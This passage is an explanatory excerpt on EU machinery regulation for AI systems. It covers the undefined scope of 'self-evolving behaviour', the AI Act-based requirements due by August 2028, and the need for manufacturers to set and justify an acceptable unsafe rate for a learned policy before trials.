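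The answer is uncertain even for the monitor because, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out, the regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. The term could cover only systems that keep learning during use, or also systems that learned beforehand and no longer change. The second group includes most machine-learning systems in use, so the definition determines how many manufacturers need an outside assessment.

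*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to add more detailed health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law. These must be based on the requirements in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments under both laws. Until standards for the new requirements exist, a high-risk AI system that complies with the relevant AI Act standards counts as meeting them.

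Neither ISO's list of main changes nor the EU's provisions on risk assessment gives a maximum unsafe rate for releasing a learned policy. The manufacturer has to choose that limit and justify it for each kind of harm, since a rate tolerable for chipped mugs may be unacceptable for crushed fingers. Choosing the limit before the trials begin prevents anyone from adjusting it to fit the results.
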